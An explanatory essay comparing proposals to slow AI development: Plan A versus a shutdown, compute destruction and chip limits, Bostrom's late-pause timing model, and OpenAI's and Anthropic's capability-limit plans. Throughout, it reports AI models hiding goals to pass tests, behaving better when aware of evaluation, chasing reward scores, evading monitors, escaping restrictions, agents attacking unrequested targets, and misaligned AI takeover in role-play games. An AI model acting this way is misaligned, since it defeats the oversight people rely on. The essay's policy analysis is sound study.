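The main alternative to Plan A is what the team calls Plan S, for shutdown. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, most likes a version in which countries would halt all work on AI capabilities for at least three to five years, then advance to expert-level AI and on to superintelligence much more slowly than in Plan A. He thinks this would be a big improvement on the present race. Grace and Dickens also favour an early stop, mainly because they expect a later one to be harder to arrange.

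Lifland prefers Plan A chiefly because he thinks any deal could collapse. He estimates a 35–40% chance, with wide error bars, that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, and he considers the two outcomes about equally likely. If a deal dissolved after three years under Plan A, better AIs would already have done a lot of alignment research and helped people make better decisions. Plan S would have achieved much less in the same time. He would therefore keep raising capabilities as long as developers could be highly confident that it was safe.

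He also guesses that a deal would be more likely to fail under Plan S, because better AI would help build technology that keeps a deal stable. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes one example from the scenario, reliable lie detection. A leader who wanted to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. Lifland is not confident in this guess, since rapid progress could also upset a deal.

According to Friedman, the team's analysis gives a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If Lifland's five-year figure is right, 60–65% of deals would still be healthy after five years and 52% after ten, so only 13–20% of those that survived the first five years would fail in the next five. The risk would therefore be greatest in the early years, when a Plan S halt would have produced few results and Plan A regulators would be raising the ceiling with the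 least experience.

Critics of Plan A reply that Plan S is much simpler, because its only rule is that nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators must keep telling good safety arguments from bad ones while the industry keeps advancing. One critic thinks nobody knows how to write rules for this, and that Plan A makes sense only if governments become surprisingly competent. The same critic cites bans on human cloning and, to some extent, restrictions on nuclear power as evidence that governments can hold a technology back. Lifland agrees that Plan S would be harder to get wrong at first.

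Another reader gave a hypothetical example of the problem. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its model subtly better. American regulators, who have 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, take weeks to understand it. By then, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Later tests suggest that the method may make models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a slightly worse test result. The reader doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way.

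The other main objection is that control might fail. One critic of Plan A doubts that even the best control methods can reliably contain top-expert-dominating AI, and doubts more strongly that dozens of companies would use the best methods every time. Suppose 24 companies run such AI for five years, and each has a 99% chance of avoiding a serious failure each year. The chance that none of them fails is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. At 99.9% a year, it rises to 89%. These figures are only illustrative, and a serious failure need not be a catastrophe, but they show a tension within Plan A, because spreading AI among many companies prevents a monopoly but also makes a control failure more likely.

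The same critic thinks today's AI is good at things that are not holding alignment research back, so better AI may not bring the solution much closer. Everybody can also recognise a limit of "no new models", while a ceiling above today's models has to be negotiated. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects that people using AI to work on alignment would probably agree on wrong answers. But thezvi quotes him as saying that trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

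Kokotajlo prefers Plan A partly because a secret project could eventually overtake everyone if the open projects stood still, whereas in Plan A the open projects could adjust their pace to stay ahead of it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the same reason and adds that a permanent pause would likely collapse.

A more drastic version of Plan S would reduce both problems. Governments would destroy a large share of AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines inside those factories. The reader who suggested this estimates that if the deal failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. This seems plausible because China, according to another reader, has been trying since about 2019 to make its own machines for printing the most advanced chips and hopes to produce working chips by 2028. A member of the AI Futures Project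 granted that the drastic version might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in Plan A, could decide the outcome in a world with almost none.

The team has also tried out these ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises, in which players act as presidents, company heads or AIs. Around ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. In about two games, players limited computing power without seeing what companies used it for. They made little progress on alignment, a new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. That supports Lifland's argument that a halt has to produce something before it ends. The games are weak evidence, though, since the team designed them and the players' assumptions about AI largely determined the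 endings.

### If the deal breaks

Kokotajlo's 15% seems too low given the team's doubts about how long the deal would last, unless a race after a collapse would be much less dangerous than a race now. If a deal has a 48% chance of declining within ten years, and half of that is outright collapse, as in Lifland's estimate, it has about a 24% chance of collapsing. If collapse restarted a race at least as dangerous as the one Kokotajlo describes, the chance of catastrophe from collapse alone would be at least 12%. That would leave at most 3 percentage points for every other failure, including the mistake by regulators that he considers most likely. These estimates come from different people, so they need not fit together exactly.

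Kokotajlo believes a deal would make a later intelligence explosion safer, since researchers would know more about alignment and countries would destroy the new chips. Forethought argues the opposite, because computing power would keep growing during the deal and could feed a much faster explosion. If each tenfold increase in computing power makes an explosion about five times faster, multiplying computing power by C makes it faster by a factor of roughly C^0.7.

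| Computing power compared with the start of the deal | Speed-up | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 100 times (2033) | 25 | 15 days |
| 1,000 times | 125 | 3 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 625 | 14 hours |

Besides faster explosions, there is a risk that countries would break the deal. Companies would still be publishing new methods, and the countries would ban the ones they thought too dangerous, so a country that broke the deal could start using all of the banned methods almost immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to try. Each government would have to worry that another was about to start in secret, which would tempt it to go first.

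The plan proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received permission from the rival government.

By the same formula, destroying computing power would work only if it were very thorough. If computing power had grown a hundredfold, destroying half of it would only reduce the speed-up from 25 times to about 15 times. In 2040, destroying 99% of all computing power would leave 100 times the original amount, and an explosion would still be 25 times faster than without a deal.

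Inspectors would also have to notice violations quickly. If they took several days, a country might already have completed an intelligence explosion, copied its new AI elsewhere or sent troops to defend its data centres. Because the plan would allow millions of expert-level AIs to exist, it would need monitoring systems that those AIs could not fool.

Forethought worries most about whether a government would go through with the destruction. A government that destroyed a cheating rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation behind nuclear deterrence could protect the cheat. To stop the rival from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could make up most of the physical economy by the 2030s. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has about half as much computing power as the United States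 by 2040, but would have only about a tenth as much if the two countries destroyed their new chips and fell back on their older stocks.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI could bomb the data centres automatically when it detects a violation. That would solve the problem of hesitation, but before anyone had solved alignment, it would give an AI the power to destroy most of the economy, and a false alarm could be ruinous.

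Forethought also worries that a collapse could leave China well placed to dominate, because it would have gained the leading companies' methods and a larger share of chips. Kokotajlo acknowledges that publishing methods is a serious concession to China but notes that the United States would keep more computing power throughout.

### Limiting chips instead

Forethought's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and to raise AI's capabilities slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, companies would have to build new data centres before they could make an intelligence explosion much faster, which takes time.

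The approach has a safety drawback, because Forethought thinks that raising capabilities with more computing power is probably safer than doing it with better software. Companies with plenty of computing power can run large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read, while companies short of it would be tempted to use smaller models that reason in internal numbers, called "neuralese". Kokotajlo similarly argues that if the only reliable alignment method needed ten times as much computing power, Plan A's builders would have enough to use it within a year or two, whereas under a ban on new chips it would slow everything down tenfold.

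He also points out that governments can destroy a data centre, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New methods could introduce errors that break existing safety techniques, and he suspects more misalignment risk comes from such changes than from running more copies of familiar AI. Better software is more likely to leak to secret projects, or to criminals who could apply it to the open-weight models they already have. Limiting chips therefore seems worse than Plan A for misuse risk, unless companies can keep their methods secret.

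A hardware limit would make a breach of the deal less dangerous, but it would also give up some of the gains that make a middle stopping point attractive. Most of the growth at the plateau comes from a workforce that expands as factories make more chips and robots. If the number of chips stayed fixed, the workforce could grow only as fast as better software reduced the computing power each AI needs. Kokotajlo thinks it would be harder to transform the economy that way.

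Forethought is unsure whether limiting chips or allowing a data-centre build-out is safer overall, but it would start by limiting chips because that decision is easier to reverse. If neuralese models proved too hard to align, governments could allow more data centres, although building them would take a while. If governments started with a build-out and then found that they could not reliably detect cheating, they would have to destroy very valuable data centres and factories, and the owners would resist. Kokotajlo calls limiting chips first a "very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with it. A participant in the discussion of the scenario thinks that heavy restrictions on chips, with algorithms still improving, could in many cases provide 15 to 30 more years.

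The argument about reversibility is strong for the first years of a deal, when inspections would be new and, by Lifland's figures, the risk of decline would be highest. It weakens if the equipment for detecting violations and shutting down chips proves reliable, because governments could then allow more chips and gain more of the benefits of expert-level AI.

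## Building AGI quickly, then pausing before deployment

Nick Bostrom would pause AI much later than Plan A does, and for a much shorter time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He recommends that developers move quickly to AGI, then wait for months or a few years before using it at full scale, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During this pause, which is mainly a halt on deployment, researchers would study and test the system and raise its capabilities slowly.

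Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky surgery for a fatal disease is a better comparison, because everyone now alive will otherwise die.

### When launching beats never launching

Suppose people now alive can expect m more years on average without superintelligence, and L more years with a safe one. Suppose also that a launch kills everyone at once with probability x. Launching then gives people (1 − x) × L more years on average, so it is better than never launching if (1 − x) × L > m, or equivalently if x < 1 − m/L.

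Bostrom sets m at 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L he assumes medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, and if that risk stayed constant, would live about 1,400 more years on average. The limit is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, L would be 60 and the limit would be 33%.

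The limit also depends on who gets the treatment. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the rich might keep it to themselves. If one person in ten received it and the rest lived as they do now, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%. If one in a hundred did, the limit would be 25%.

Bostrom told another critic that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the risk level above which launching no longer raises life expectancy, in a model that ignores many other considerations.

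### Waiting for more safety

People could also launch later, since safety research can lower the risk while they wait. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it to 45%, which is worth 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years, plus a year of ordinary life. In Bostrom's model, each person also has a 2.5% chance (1/40) of dying during that year and missing a launch worth 700 years on average. That is an expected loss of 17.5 years, much less than the gain, so waiting is clearly better.

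As the risk falls, each further year of waiting removes less of it, and the loss from dying before launch grows. The best plan is to launch when the two balance, which happens when the risk reaches (1/m − 1/L) / (1/m + r). Here r is the continuous rate at which risk falls (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year).

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
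|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast and, unless the risk is extreme, pointless if it is very slow. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world, and the risk at which to launch ranges from 1% to 69% depending on the row.

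The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. Its 2.5% yearly chance of death would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of people. The average person has 40 years left, but fewer than one in 40 people will die in each of the next few years. With 0.8% in the formula, and risk falling by 10% a year, the launch point drops from 19% to about 6%. Someone starting from a 20% risk would then wait roughly ten years instead of 8 months.

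### Discounting, quality of life and the worse off

Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time. The table shows the best waiting time when risk falls by 10% a year, and each row includes the refinements in the rows above it.

| Model | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
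| Life is twice as good after a safe launch | none | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. It favors a later launch, because the centuries at stake lose most of their value while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all of its weight. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. If safety never improved, the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile would then be 44% instead of 97%. The 97% figure assumes that people value a year of life in the 30th century as much as next year.

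The better life would be after launch, the less willing people are to wait, but only up to a point. If risk falls by 10% a year, waiting is still best whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good that life would be, because the main concern becomes reaching it at all. Discounting the future otherwise favors waiting, but a large enough improvement makes it favor launching sooner, since people who discount do not want to postpone something so good.

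Risk aversion delays the launch further. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, so Bostrom assumes that each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. With all of these refinements, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people launch when the risk is still about 21%.

Giving priority to the worse off moves the launch date earlier, though Bostrom does not calculate by how much. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many would not live long enough for a safer one. Under the simplest formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about 4 months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years.

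This argument weakens if people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from more years. Priority would then go to the young, who would want to wait longer. Bostrom rejects the idea because illness and loneliness are most of what makes old age hard, and he expects superintelligence to relieve both. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

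### Why the pause comes late

Bostrom places the pause after AGI is built because he expects a "safety windfall", a period of rapid safety progress once the system exists. Researchers could then study the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which methods will carry over. He expects this progress to slow soon because they would solve the easiest problems first.

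In his main illustration, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. A risk of 50% at the start falls like this:

| Time since AGI | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3.6 months | 35% |
| 1.3 years | 26% |
| 6.3 years | 20% |

The first 16 months of the pause lower the risk by 24 percentage points, and the next five years lower it by only 6. With these rates, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom assumed that progress slows at 1.3 and 6.3 years, so these lengths come mostly from his assumptions. The model does support the rule of thumb that a pause should continue while the research is still going well.

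The safety windfall is why the best pause is short and comes after AGI is built. If risk instead fell by a steady 5% a year, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be nearly six years, allowing for discounting and a better life afterwards. There would also be no special reason to pause after AGI rather than before. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect a windfall but no evidence of its size. Carlsmith also expects capable AI to help a lot with safety research, but some critics of Plan A doubt that AI is good at the parts of alignment research that limit progress.

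The advice to hurry towards AGI has a limit too. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If a launch today would carry a 20% or 50% risk, the best plan in the model is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. If it would carry an 80% risk, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years. When AGI is further away, even people very pessimistic about alignment have a reason to hurry. If AGI is 20 years away and the other assumptions stay the same, the best plan for an 80% launch risk today is to launch about 13 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

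Test results could decide when to launch, instead of a fixed date. In another version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and could be 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. The average risk estimate at the first test is 40%, which falls to 24% after a pass and rises to 64% after a failure. In the main illustration, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years but lowers the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

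Even that modest gain depends on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. A system that hid its goals until after launch could pass every time, so researchers would learn nothing from a pass about the risk that matters most.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. Like others, he worries about backlash against an early pause and about unused computing power making later progress explosive. He adds that hasty rules could produce "safety theater", where companies put their effort into paperwork while the real dangers remain. Work might also move to less careful developers or to secret government programmes. A ban that exempted national security would push AI into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

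A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time. The people who decide may always be fairly young and healthy, because a new group will have taken over by the time they are old, so each group would have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but a single dominant company or an international body could keep postponing deployment.

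For these reasons he is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater danger of military control. A worldwide ban with good inspections could avoid that danger, but it is the most likely to become permanent.

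He also insists his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He treats the date as something one person could choose, and nobody has that power.

### Misuse during the pause

Criminals outside the company gain little from a system they can't use. They still have the models already on the market, so misuse stays at about the level of the last release. The short pause also limits the total harm. With the invented figures from the first worked example, 9 units of misuse a year add up to about 12 over 1.3 years, compared with 45 over a five-year hold at expert level.

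But a fast approach to AGI could give the public very capable models before the pause begins. If open-weight developers were not bound by the pause, they might match the withheld system within 16 months, since they trail the leaders by only months. Somebody could also steal the weights and run the system without safeguards.

Withholding an AGI protects the public from misuse by outsiders but not by its owners. A few people would control an ability that nobody else had, and could use it against competitors or their own government. Bostrom mentions coups and concentrated power mainly as risks of military programmes, but a private company with a secret AGI raises the same problem.

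Bostrom also considers the possibility that near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the means to make biological weapons. In his model, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under 7 months when the initial risk is 20%. But that doubling adds 2.5 percentage points a year, so misuse would have to kill about 200 million people a year, or carry a 2.5% yearly chance of killing everyone, to have the same effect. Smaller dangers would barely change the best length for the pause, so misuse is a weak reason to cut it short.

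Loss of control could matter more. In the model, the new system can cause a catastrophe only at launch, not while researchers are working on it. But OpenAI's unreleased models got past their restrictions at least twice in 2026. In Gan's illustration, the loss-of-control risk starts at about 0.2% a month, which is close to 2.5% a year. Pausing while the finished system runs inside the company adds risk unless containment is strong.

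Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments need trials and then years to reach everyone. But Plan A predicts cures for major diseases during its long hold at expert level, and if this is right, Bostrom's reasoning favours a longer pause.

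One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough on ageing is without superintelligence, though he admits it could move the date considerably. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees that as another reason to pause as late as possible.

### Counting only people now alive

The most common objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this way of valuing outcomes "deeply sociopathic". He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that one of them would probably have ended humanity.

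Bostrom answered that he does not think this is the right view all things considered. He treats it as one of several moral theories that each get some weight in a "moral parliament", and he wanted to know what it implies. In earlier work he had counted future people fully and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the case for giving extinction extraordinary weight to that work, and argues against that case.

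Even a little concern for future generations changes how long to wait before launch. One commenter reran the simplest model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. None of the cases Bostrom considered still called for an immediate launch. The commenter also found a misprint in Bostrom's results, where a wait of 14.3 years should be 31.4.

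With that sacrifice, about a quarter of people now alive would die before the launch at the model's death rate, compared with under 2% in the selfish plan. The model overstates near-term deaths, so the true share would be perhaps 10%. In exchange, humanity's chance of surviving the launch would rise by about 12 percentage points. Many people who care mainly about their own families might accept that trade, since their children would be among those who benefit.

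Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people also want the world to go on and want to live in a world they understand, and that adding up healthy years misses this. He also thought the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the decision and the analysis would only help.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for never discussing consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's people to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He also fears that AI company leaders will take Bostrom's conclusion as encouragement and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom did state those assumptions openly. But unlike patients who choose surgery for themselves, a few companies would be choosing for billions of people, many of whom would refuse at a far lower risk than 20%.

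### Who could hold it

The plan also needs somebody able to stop at the last moment. Bostrom says any company's lead is only a few months, so a company might manage the first 3.6 months of his pause alone, but not the 1.3 years in his main illustration. Dickens expects a late pause to be harder, mainly because of the money at stake, and his reasons would apply most strongly at that point.

Hurrying also makes it harder to pause later, because in a race the leading developer has less of a lead to use up while it pauses. If American and Chinese developers were level as danger approached, Bostrom thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Inspectors need training and access, and governments take years to agree on either, so the two countries would have to prepare the deal while their companies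 were still rushing towards AGI.

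## Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In late 2026 the two leading AI companies published plans for slowing AI development. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise that limit as safeguards improve. Anthropic wants laws that require developers to show that their models are safe, and to wait before using them to build stronger ones. Both plans would let AI keep improving, so neither sets a fixed stopping point.

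### OpenAI's moving limit

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. They therefore want a limit on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. At each capability threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough to continue.

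Plan A and Bostrom's plan both end the hold once researchers have made AI safe enough, whereas Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even on aligned AI. They would let AI become smarter than people up to some limit, but they do not say what that limit is, who would enforce it or what the penalty for exceeding it would be.

They also do not explain how human abilities would grow. If a person with an AI assistant counts as more capable, every better assistant would raise the limit, so it would restrain very little.

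They are more definite about the first threshold. Models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so developers would have to show that people can still follow what a model is doing. Companies now monitor models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks a model's general intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, and that later training brings out abilities the model already has.

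The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity = e^loss. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its loss is 1.15 and its perplexity is 3.16, so on average it was about as unsure as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. Its loss would be 0.79 and its perplexity 2.19.

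OpenAI publishes the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, and measures it on a fixed sample of its own code. The table combines Pachocki's figures with one for an unreleased model, taken from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Loss | Perplexity | What happened at this level |
|---|---|---|
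| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.73 | 2.1 | OpenAI's strongest unreleased model in November 2026 |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects major new abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up. The unreleased model's loss is about 0.03 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Another drop of the same size would take OpenAI to the edge of the range in which he expects surprises.

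A limit on loss has an advantage over tests for dangerous abilities, which cover only the dangers that testers have thought of. A company can also measure loss right after pretraining, before it teaches the model to act on its own. But Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 might therefore stop AI development just before a dangerous ability appears, or long after.

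### Why the scores are hard to compare

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Companies train on different mixtures of text and test on different samples, so their scores can't be compared directly. The losses Anthropic has published for its released models range from 0.313 for Claude 1 (2023) to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. If these were read on OpenAI's scale, even Claude 1 would absurdly appear far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

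Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pachocki hopes that companies will find ways to compare their models once they are more open about their scores. An outside body could give every model the same secret text and measure its loss per character, though it would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data.

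The lowest possible loss is above zero because no model can predict every token with certainty, but nobody knows its value. Going from 0.76 to 0.73 would close about 12% of the remaining gap if the floor were 0.5, and half of it if the floor were 0.7. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will bring larger jumps in intelligence, so companies might have to set each new limit closer to the last.

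Perplexity also does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not measure what models gain by reasoning at length before they answer. Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

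### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He praised Pachocki for publishing the figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but had three objections to using it as a limit.

One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

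| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. In 2026, METR found the opposite mismatch at OpenAI, where loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before but the rise in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

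Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game a limit on loss. A developer could change how it finishes pretraining so that the loss looks worse while the final model is just as good. Customers would not notice, because they never use the pretrained model directly. But a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to look weak on a broad capability test, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

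The remaining objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in how one rewards a model can teach it to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have also behaved better. In automated tests, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67.

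Four models from one company are thin evidence. Kaplan also admits that Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of that. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people can see less of it. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when asked. But he expects the AI systems that monitor models to improve along with them.

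His alternative is to keep loss as an early warning and also track finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is a better guide to danger than perplexity alone, and the o3 example is hard to rebut. But it is harder to turn into a limit, because someone must decide what to do when one measure looks alarming and the others do not.

Kaplan's figures also show that a limit has to cover models that companies have not released. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index, while the strongest model the company was using internally in November scored 186.3. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the internal model.

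### Anthropic's plan to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown on 12 September. His first reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

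He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. The models of 2026 are far more useful to study, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside every leading company, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he also suggested checkpoints. Once a model reached a given level of ability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further.

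Amodei does not want a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises to stop if he changes his mind about safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes advanced AI can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone, including China.

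In the second essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, gives the details:

- Developers would assess the risks before releasing a model, before training a new frontier model and before using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit models. Officials could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
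- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large jump in ability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security did not match its capability level.

The last of these is close to OpenAI's thresholds, but Amodei would have officials enforce it. thezvi supports the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. A company could satisfy the letter of the law with a harmless-looking risk report, and thezvi thinks Anthropic has written one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another that it really uses. Evaluators have also not had full access so far, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

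### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan on its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety work and is moving more than 100 others. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws.

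Smaller-scale research has continued, so this is only a partial pause. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled in a year, so even if the company had made no progress for six weeks, it would have made about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace in the other 46 weeks. The delay gives engineers time to fix particular problems but does little to slow Anthropic overall.

The company is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on more capable ones, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod that keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

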